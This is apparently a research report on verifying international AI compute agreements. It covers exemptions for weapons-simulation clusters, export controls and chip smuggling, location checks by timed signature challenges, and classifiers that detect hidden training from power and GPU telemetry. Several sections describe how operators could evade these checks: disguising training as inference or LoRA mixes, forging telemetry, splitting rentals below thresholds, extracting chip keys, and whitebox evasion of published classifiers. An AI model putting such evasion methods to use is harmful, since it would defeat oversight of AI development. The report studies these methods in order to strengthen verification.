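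Emulation speeds up the multiplication of dense matrices, but many weapons codes do something else. LANL describes its hardest codes as full of branches and scattered memory accesses. They spend much of their time waiting for data, so slow 64-bit arithmetic affects them less. By LANL's figures, a Blackwell chip can read 8 trillion bytes per second from memory, which is 1 trillion 64-bit numbers. If a code does one operation on each number, a Blackwell Ultra's 1.25 trillion operations per second are enough to keep up. If it does ten, the arithmetic takes about eight times as long as fetching the data. Weak 64-bit units would therefore slow some simulations a lot and others hardly at all.

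A chip with strong 64-bit units can also be good at AI. In November 2025, El Capitan led both the TOP500 ranking and a separate ranking for mixed-precision arithmetic, which is closer to what AI uses.

LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place, looks more like a pure simulation machine. It has only CPUs, and lower precision raised its speed by a factor of 3.6, from 2.198 to 7.92 exaflops. TOP500 attributes this modest gain to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. But LineShine is so large that if AI training ran at even half the higher speed, it would roughly match the example site of 10,000 accelerators, which works at 4 exaflops.

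### How export controls dealt with the overlap

The US government faced this problem before large language models existed. In February 2015 the Commerce Department added China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres to its Entity List, so exporters needed a licence to supply them. The department said it believed two of their machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, were being used for work on nuclear explosives. It also refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. China developed its own accelerator for the upgrade, and in 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest using Chinese processors.

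In October 2022 the department went further and restricted exports for supercomputers anywhere in China, whoever owned them. The rule applied when an exporter knew that its goods were for a machine with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (10^17 FLOP per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit limit. Reaching it with Blackwell Ultras would take about 80,000 chips, but about 2,700 would be enough to reach the 32-bit limit. Without the 32-bit limit, many very large clusters would have fallen outside the definition because Nvidia cut its chips' 64-bit speed.

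The 2022 definition doesn't mention what the machine computes. If a weather centre and a weapons laboratory have the same hardware, the definition covers both machines or neither, which suggests that the department didn't expect to be able to tell them apart after the sale. Separate controls on individual AI chips, which began at the same time, also depend on a chip's specifications.

Even a ban on a single, well-known buyer has been hard to enforce. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, has been on the Entity List since 1997. In January 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, in *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, that the academy had bought Intel and Nvidia chips from resellers in China at least a dozen times in two and a half years. The newspaper also found that at least 34 of the academy's research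 papers from the previous decade mentioned American chips. Experts told the newspaper that at least seven of those papers could have applications to maintaining nuclear weapons. The chips the academy bought were common ones for data centres and personal computers, and the purchases don't prove that anyone ran a weapons code on them. Export controls may have slowed China down, but LineShine's measured speed is 22 times the 64-bit figure in the 2022 rule.

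### Clusters that nobody else may inspect

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Each country truthfully declares that one of its clusters simulates nuclear weapons, and each refuses to let foreigners inspect it. Neither is likely to change its mind, because the simulation codes and their inputs are among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Both would probably want an exemption for such clusters.

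An exemption for El Capitan would cover a very large amount of computing. Each of its AMD chips has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the figure assumed for the example site. At the same 40% utilisation, El Capitan would work at about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second, enough to pass 10^25 FLOP in six and a half days and 10^26 in about 65. The laboratory could run its declared simulations for 51 weeks of the year and break the agreement in the remaining week. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about one terabyte at 16 bits per weight, so somebody could carry it out of the building on a pocket-sized drive.

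The declaration could even remain true that week. If "stockpile work" includes AI assistants for weapons designers, as it already does at Livermore and Los Alamos, a frontier training run might count. The agreement would have to exempt a type of workload (simulation) rather than a purpose (stockpile work). The other side would then need to check the workload type from outside, perhaps from the cluster's power draw, and the owner might consider even that too revealing.

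The exception for submarine fuel is a partial precedent, but inspectors could learn much less from chips than from fuel, as Venado shows. In 2024 a foreign inspector could in principle have examined Venado's open scientific work. A year later the same 2,560 chips were on a classified network, and an inspector who counted them again could not have learned from the count what they had computed since the first visit.

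The two sides could instead limit the size of exempt clusters. To keep a cluster from reaching 10^25 FLOP within a year, they would have to limit it to about 800 accelerators of the kind at the example site. Venado has more than three times that many, and El Capitan has 56 times that many. The limit would have to shrink with each generation of chips as they get faster. According to LANL's figures, a Rubin GPU does 8-bit arithmetic almost nine times as fast as a Hopper. If training speeds up in proportion, the limit would fall to about 90 Rubins, not much more than one 72-GPU rack.

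Mission's most complex simulations will run on Ranger's CPUs, which suggests another compromise. A state could keep a CPU cluster of that size closed and open its GPU clusters to some form of checking. The United States would have to change its plans to do this, because Sandstone and Starlight will also run classified simulations and share software and storage with Ranger. Without such a separation, the safest assumption for a verifier is that an exempt cluster spends all its time on training, so the verifier would have to count the cluster's full capacity against whatever limit the two states had agreed.

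## What do location checks and end-use promises establish today?

A verifier can count a cluster's full capacity against a limit only if it knows which chips are in the cluster, and American export controls depend on the same knowledge. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but many have arrived anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total computing power and 66 times that of the example site.

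The range is wide because most of the evidence comes from smugglers who got caught. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says in an interview that it matters a lot whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden (CSET and Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). If the known part is 300,000, the total would be 600,000 with 50% hidden and 3 million with 90% hidden. The higher figure is well above the top of Epoch AI's range.

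Feldgoise gives two reasons why smuggling is easy. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American police rarely get a chance to intercept them. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, looks for missing chips using trade records, intelligence, tips, company disclosures and visits to buyers. Location verification would add evidence from the chip itself.

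### How a timed challenge works

The leading method for checking a chip's location relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Each chip holds a secret key, a long random number that it uses to sign messages. The verifier holds a matching public key, which it can use to check the chip's signatures but not to produce them. A check has four steps.

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
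2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that the right chip signed the right number.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new and random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Because only the chip has the key, another computer closer to the server can't answer in its place. The maximum distance is

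distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's signed answer comes back one millisecond after the verifier's request, the round trip is at most 300 km, so the chip is at most 150 km away. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to about 100 km. A cautious verifier would still use 150 km, because a smuggler might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre. The chip also takes some time to sign, so it is probably closer than the calculation suggests.

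Suppose a company ships a chip to Singapore, and a landmark server there receives the chip's reply in 5 milliseconds. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, and light would need about 13 milliseconds for the round trip. So the chip is not in China, whatever software its owner has installed.

Response time sets only a maximum distance between the chip and a landmark, because an owner can delay an answer but cannot speed it up. A fast answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow one could mean smuggling, a busy network or a cable that takes a long detour. Using several landmarks narrows down where the chip could be, because it must be within the maximum distance from each of them.

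*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that timed challenges are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. It also found them precise enough for export controls.

### Accuracy, cost and ways around the check

CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of light, an unexplained delay of a fifth of a millisecond would add that much to the maximum distance. Location checks can therefore tell Singapore from China, but they may not be able to tell it from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait, and they can't tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

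In September 2026 CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compared timed challenges with alternatives including GPS, inventory software, and inspections in person, by post and by video. It judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise says only timed challenges and inspections in person currently meet all four criteria. He and his colleagues also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed challenges. They recommend using timed challenges to produce leads and a small number of inspections to follow them up.

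IAPS expected a software-only system for checking chips' locations to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial". AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only have to update the chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them, because the chips can already communicate.

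CSET also warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Some are apparent from the four steps. A smuggler can keep a chip off the internet so that it never responds, and the verifier then has to decide whether the missing response indicates smuggling, since honest owners also unplug broken chips. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can put the key in a cheap computer next to the landmark and send the chip anywhere. The check is therefore only as reliable as the hardware's protection of the key, which is also true of the signed statements that chips can produce about their own computations.

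The landmark servers and the records also need protection. CSET recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the servers, and that a single body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after it changes hands several times. Without such a record, a verifier could learn that a chip was in Malaysia but not know whether it was supposed to be there.

Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British think tank BISI, describes owners who pass inspections by displaying non-working replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. A timed challenge would expose the replicas, because they have no key to sign with. An inspector can look for a chip that has stopped responding, so the two methods complement each other.

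However, export enforcement can work with weaker evidence than a treaty can. Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement as finding and breaking up large smuggling rings, and accepts that some chips will get through. A chip that stops responding is a good reason to send an inspector to a warehouse, but it would be weak grounds for accusing another state of breaking an agreement.

### The Chip Security Act

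Eight members of the House from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A House committee approved a revised version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this mechanism doesn't have to be a timed challenge. The department could choose a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects to the word "periodic" because owners who can predict an audit can move chips before it happens. Random or short-notice inspections would prevent this.

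The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He also said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

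Foster's story is one supporter's memory of a conversation, but there is other evidence that the technology works. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, reports that prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia has called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". It also says the industry's position is circular, because trade groups want proof that the method works on a global scale before the law requires it, but nobody can get that proof without deploying it widely. The industry still has a point, since a prototype for cooperative users is much easier to build than a system that works on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

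Nvidia has since moved some way towards what the bill proposes. On 30 November, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that it combines communication delays with telemetry, the readings that chips and servers report about themselves. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start.

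The Chip Security Act is now one of three chip measures that congressional leaders want to attach to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The final text was still unpublished the next day. Foster plans to propose a stricter measure next year that would require owners to have a licence to operate advanced GPUs and prevent a chip from connecting until somebody had verified the licence.

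### Promises about users and uses

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* divides export checks into three kinds: end-location (where the chip is), end-user (who has or can access it) and end-use (what they do with it). A timed challenge provides evidence only about location. Governments have long relied on paperwork to check users and uses. An exporter applying for a licence names the buyer and describes the intended use. The buyer may have to sign an end-user statement promising not to resell the goods or use them for a forbidden purpose. The government can also attach further conditions to the licence.

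End-use promises have some force because a buyer who lies gives prosecutors a false document to show a court. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork helped move Nvidia chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But prosecutors needed other evidence to discover that the paperwork was false, and a false promise about use would be harder to expose than a false address.

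BIS can also send officials to the buyer. Before approving a licence, they can check that the company exists and does the sort of business it described. After delivery, they can check that the goods arrived. In China they need the cooperation of the Chinese Commerce Ministry, so they can't visit unannounced. Even on a surprise visit, an official looking at an accelerator could read its serial number but not see what it is computing, whereas an official looking at a machine tool may see the parts it is making. Nvidia makes its own visits after delivery and says they are meant to ensure that products "remain where they are permitted to be".

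Recent sales to China show the same gap between checking a chip and checking its use. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. An independent laboratory had to confirm the chips' technical capabilities before shipment. Buyers had to show that they had adequate security procedures, and they were not allowed to use the chips for military purposes. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, but it cannot test how a buyer intends to use the chip. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences, so there has been little chance to see whether the conditions work.

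BIS also required applicants to its National Validated End User scheme for approved foreign buyers to be able to verify that chips had not left the destination country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS named timed challenges as one possible way to do this. The requirement strengthened the promise about the chips' location but not the promise about their use.

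Cloud companies are better placed to check users because they know who pays for their chips, how many each customer rents and for how long. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies should keep such records for governments, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. They thought a cloud company could often estimate the type and size of a customer's workload without reading its code or data.

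Nvidia now requires neoclouds to disclose their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any GPUs. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to a report in The Information. But a shell company can rent chips as easily as buy them, so the list is useful only if the neocloud has found out who really owns its customers.

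Customer checks also depend on the chips' owner and user being different companies. If the company at the example site runs its own models on its own chips, it is both cloud provider and customer, and no third party has any records. The same is true of a government running its own cluster. These cases would probably matter most in an agreement between states.

### When the chip stays put and the user is elsewhere

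A Chinese company can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. It can send its code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights, while every chip stays at its licensed address. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described remote access as a path of least resistance for buyers whom export controls would otherwise stop.

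According to BIS (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count as well.

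Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip at the example site does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore

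12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips,

or 7.5% of the site. At 40% utilisation, 750 of these chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. Chinese customers who stayed just below the threshold would thus need slightly more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the line in EU law.

The threshold applies to each data centre, or to several that are "linked", meaning they share resources and work as a unified whole. A customer could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in total, without reaching the threshold anywhere. Using all 7,000 chips for one training run would be slow and might make the data centres count as linked. But the customer could easily give the data centres separate jobs, such as serving users or generating text for reinforcement learning.

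The rule also covers later changes of customer. If a data centre starts with American customers and then rents more than 750 chips to Chinese ones, the change can require a licence even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The same rule requires licences for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion.

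Like the 2022 supercomputer rule, this one depends on the amount of hardware, not the computation, but it also depends on who the customer is. A data centre that rents 800 chips to a Chinese hospital chain to read X-rays is over the threshold, but the rule doesn't apply if it rents all 10,000 to an American company to train a dangerous model. That may be reasonable for a policy meant to limit China's access to computing power, but it would be a poor model for an agreement about what anyone may do with AI.

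Enforcement will depend on contracts, payments and company registers, because no instrument in the data centre can detect where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. A timed challenge measures only the distance from the landmark to the chip, which is the same whether the person instructing the chip is in the next room or in Shanghai.

### A perfect check on 10,000 chips

Suppose location checks become perfect, so that every chip at the example site answers a challenge once a minute, the answers locate it to within a metre, and nobody can steal a key. After 30 days, the verifier knows that all 10,000 chips were in the building the whole time and that together they performed at most about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, their output at full speed.

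That upper limit is useful, but it applies only to registered chips. Another 1,000 accelerators in the basement that were not registered would receive no challenges, so the check would not detect them.

Below the limit, the company's claims about the type of workload, the computation and its purpose could all be false without changing any of the answers to the challenges.

Signing a random number takes a tiny fraction of a second, and the signature contains no information about the chip's other work. The verifier would have received the same answers if half the chips had been idle all month.

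## Can a workload be recognised from its power use and utilisation?

A chip's power use rises and falls in different patterns when it serves a chatbot, trains a model or simulates the weather. Workload classification tries to infer the type of work from indirect signals such as these patterns, without looking at code or data. If this works, it could test the claim that the example site does only inference. The main experiments in which operators try to cheat date from 2026.

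### Why training leaves a trace

Every operation on a chip switches transistors, which takes energy. Because the backward pass needs about twice as many operations as the forward pass, training on a passage of text takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it. Rahman and Tajdari call this a fundamental constraint. An operator can spread the energy use over a longer time or train less, but cannot train without the backward pass.

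Total energy is poor evidence of whether a chip is training or running inference, because a chip running inference on three times as much text uses about as much energy as one that is training. Energy also doesn't convert simply into FLOP. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden, because the energy per operation depends on the number format and the data, and the operator controls both.

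Another possible clue is how many operations a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 billion bytes. To write one token of an answer for one user, the chip fetches all the weights and does 200 billion operations, or one per byte. To read a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it can fetch the weights once and use them for every token, or 1,000 operations per byte. Training also handles many tokens at once, so by this measure it resembles reading a prompt. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 deliberately awkward non-training setups on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range for training.

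The timing of the work is more revealing. A chip's power briefly dips during the weight update at the end of each training step. Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp attribute this to the chip mostly moving numbers in and out of memory during the update instead of multiplying them. Inference has no weight update, so it doesn't produce this dip.

Large training runs also produce a pattern across chips. Thousands of accelerators compute together at high power, then exchange gradients at lower power, and repeat this cycle roughly once a second. In a chatbot service, requests arrive at different times, so the chips' power peaks tend to even out. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the rated power unused at its synchronised peaks, while inference left about 21%.

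### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry that Nvidia chips already provide. They recorded nine signals once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the computer. Their dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell data-centre accelerator. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

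The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined by vote. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a short window of readings, such as whether the power rises and falls at regular intervals. The version meant for real use has one forest to detect whether the work is AI and another to distinguish training from inference. The forest used to detect training doesn't take absolute levels of power and memory into account, so an operator can't evade it just by turning the power down.

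With half-minute windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection. It was also more than 99% accurate on a GPU model that Rahman and Tajdari had left out of the training data.

The collection included 421 runs in which they disguised training as something else. Over five rounds they invented disguises, retrained the classifier on them and invented more, until they had 20 families of disguise. Some made the chip look less busy or use less memory, while others imitated different programs or mixed training with inference. Once the classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, it recognised it every time.

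A real cheat would probably try something new, so they also hid each family from the classifier in turn and tested it on that family. Accuracy averaged 95.2% over the 18 families whose inventors had no inside knowledge, although it was only 59% on one of them. The average was 92.2% over all 20, including two families whose inventors had studied an earlier version of the classifier. (Gargiulo and Kulp's paper gives this average as 98.2%, which is the figure for the whole collection.)

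The average fell only from 95.2% to 92.2% because two families out of 20 have little effect on it. The classifier caught 87% of the workloads in one of those families and 43% in the other. The family with the 43% rate combined a lot of inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

Training that used several chips was harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it in every family, partly because chips that train together exchange data in recognisable ways.

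All these results assume that nobody forges the telemetry. In the funding proposal *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman acknowledges that software on the same machine could insert false readings, and proposes a test rig with external sensors for electric current, heat, sound and magnetic fields.

Some evidence already suggests that external sensors would help. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a meter and compared the meter's readings with the GPU's own. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU reported. Some disguises kept the CPU so busy that the gap grew to 180–230 watts, which the GPU's telemetry could not show.

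### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current from outside the chip with a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a wire. They put the coil on the cable that supplies most of the power to one Nvidia H200. The verifier can own such a probe, and the operator's software can't change its readings.

The study used 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, with 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 open-weight language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256, so the very fast sampling was mostly unnecessary.

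Another 680 recordings contained four types of disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on each type after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three types but only 48–88% for the fourth, which again mixed LoRA with inference. They then added a rule to check for the brief dip during the weight update, and detection rose to at least 98%. Because they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, the result shows that a verifier can fix a known weakness but does not show that it could handle an unfamiliar disguise.

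The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. With the same slowdown, a run of 10^25 FLOP at the example site would take between 40 and 94 days instead of 29. That gives a verifier more time, but a patient operator might accept the delay.

All the inference recordings in this study were of models reading prompts, not writing answers, although a chatbot does both. This made the test harder in one respect, because reading a prompt is the part of inference that most resembles training. But it also means the 97% figure doesn't cover a large part of what an inference site does.

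In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings, also from an H200 but with a much smaller model and different sampling. Gargiulo and Kulp had hardened one classifier against disguised workloads, and it labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other, which wasn't hardened, mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows, but it missed all the training in one run where training and inference shared the chip. High accuracy in one laboratory therefore didn't carry over to another, even with the same type of chip.

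### Recordings of declared work

Kimpson's own method doesn't need examples of cheating. The verifier records the chip doing each kind of work in the declaration, then uses a program called an isolation forest to look for anything different. The program repeatedly splits the recorded data at random points. It takes many splits to separate a window of readings from others that resemble it, so the program flags any window that is separated after only a few.

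Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. A detection program flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those with five types of disguise, although none of the disguises had been adapted to defeat it. In continuous use, the program raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

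That alarm rate was measured mostly on an idle chip, which ran inference for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. There were no alarms in that half-hour, but it is too short to rule out a true rate as high as about six an hour during inference.

This method suits a declared-use agreement because it checks whether the chip is doing what its owner said. But an alarm shows only that the work is undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. A company that forgot to declare a new scientific program would look just like one that was secretly training.

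The method also depends heavily on the recordings. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of declared work, the alarm may go off almost constantly, but the problem is at least obvious. If the operator trains during the recording session, the program can learn to accept training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and occasionally running known training to check that the alarm still works. One session isn't enough either. In a small test, a program using recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. A company with hundreds of models would have to let the verifier record every kind of work it declares, and nobody has measured how much effort that would take.

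### Timed puzzles

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues consider a verifier who can't trust either the chip or the computer around it. The verifier gives the chip puzzles and times the answers, which come late if the chip is busy with something else. In tests on two Nvidia chips, the older T4 and the H100, larger language models running alongside the puzzles generally caused longer delays.

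In another test, 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory was filled with random data, and the chip had to read the data to answer questions. Answers took over a third of a second longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead. A large language model left too little room on the chip for all the data, so the delay revealed that the model was there.

These tests measure how busy a chip is and can't distinguish training from inference. They could help check a claim that 1,000 chips are idle, but not a claim that those chips are serving customers. Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold or measure error rates. The tests also burden honest owners, because continuous puzzles slow other work and the memory test takes up most of an H100's 80 gigabytes.

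### Ten windows in 10,000

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would raise more false alarms than true ones even if 100 of the example site's chips were secretly training, and the balance gets worse as violations get rarer. If only 10 of 10,000 windows contain training, the same error rates (98.9% of training caught, 3.06% of other work flagged) give:

10 × 0.989 ≈ 10 true alarms

9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306 false alarms

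At the example site, only about one alarm in 32 would be correct. Each of the 10,000 chips would produce one window every half minute, so there would be 306 false alarms every half minute, too many for anyone to investigate. In the study's own collection, about 97% of alarms were correct, but most of those runs were training.

Repeated readings can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose instead that 10 of the site's 10,000 chips are training continuously, and the verifier acts only when it flags the same chip three times in a row. If errors are independent, a chip that is not training gets three false flags with probability 0.0306³, or about 0.00003. The expected number of false alarms falls from 306 to 0.3, while the chance of detecting a training chip falls only from 98.9% to 96.7%.

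But errors are often correlated, because a chip that serves an unusual model looks unusual all day. In the extreme case, the same 306 chips always run something that resembles training, so the verifier still has the same 306 false alarms after a thousand readings. The verifier could investigate them once and add the cause to a list of harmless patterns, but an operator might then try to disguise training as one of those patterns.

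A verifier could also monitor a whole building's power with one meter instead of 10,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. This rhythm drifts, for example when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes. On simulated power data, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needed only about two meter readings a second.

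A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive windows. They calculated *p*, the share of honest windows that look at least as suspicious as the new one, and multiplied a running score by

1 ÷ (2√*p*).

The score rises fivefold if only 1% of honest windows look as suspicious as the one being tested (*p* = 0.01), and falls by about 30% if half do. It starts at 1 and triggers an alarm above 1,000, which takes five windows in a row with *p* = 0.01. At an honest site the multiplier averages about 1, so if errors are independent, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most about one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

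Of the disguises tested, the most effective varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined score still detected 44% of the disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long the test continued. Each simulated run kept the same basic rhythm all day, and at some rhythms the disguise worked in almost every window, so the misses were correlated too.

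The disguise also made training less efficient. In a real test with a small model, disguised training needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss.

A building-wide meter can give false alarms, since any large job with a regular cycle can look like training, including some kinds of inference. It can also miss training that nobody is trying to hide. Data centres may install batteries to smooth their power demand for the electricity grid, and these could hide the rhythm of training unless the verifier put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

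### Will the operator know the classifier?

Rahman and Tajdari call an attacker who knows the classifier "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing it. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a LessWrong post, argues that this would be normal between states, because countries that distrust each other would want to inspect the classifier before accepting its results. They would therefore know how it works without having to steal it.

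The post seems right about treaties. A cloud company that watches its customers has a better chance of keeping its classifier secret, so the "disaster" label makes more sense in that case. But Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier, so a cloud company would have to use a different version to keep it secret.

If the post is right, the 95.2% average is the wrong number for a treaty, and the 87% and 43% figures may also be too optimistic. Those two figures are for a classifier that Rahman and Tajdari retrained after the attackers had studied it. Against the version the attackers had studied, the best disguise escaped detection up to 94% of the time. The defenders could retrain again, but under a treaty the other side would presumably get to inspect the new version too.

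An operator who knows how a detector works can't always evade it. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knew their method, its settings and its alarm threshold, and still caught most disguised runs within a day. Their method depends less on secrecy because it relies on a rhythm that is expensive to remove. However, they tried only a limited set of disguises in a simulation, and a state with a large budget might find a better one.

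The post proposes publishing the method but keeping the measurement times secret. An operator then couldn't time training to fall between checks, but secrecy wouldn't help against a disguise that works all the time. According to the post, the expense and delay of a disguise also might not deter everyone, because people planning catastrophic misuse "can pay and they can wait". The same may be true of a government that badly wants a prohibited model.

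### What nobody has tested

The largest real training run in these experiments used eight chips.

| Study | Hardware | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Up to 8 Nvidia GPUs in one machine | 70 billion weights |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One Nvidia H200 | 21 billion |
| Kimpson | One Nvidia H200 | 168 million |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre; one Nvidia A100 to measure the cost of disguise | 30 million |

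Rahman and Tajdari expect training on larger clusters to remain recognisable, because thousands of chips would have to exchange even more data. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a cluster of thousands of real chips or on a frontier model. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their simulation on published measurements, but they had to design the inference part themselves and couldn't compare it with a real facility.

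The ordinary workloads in the tests were also simpler than those at a commercial site. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a service with many simultaneous users, or disguises that use custom low-level code. Reinforcement learning could be especially hard to classify, because it mixes inference with training, as some of the disguises do.

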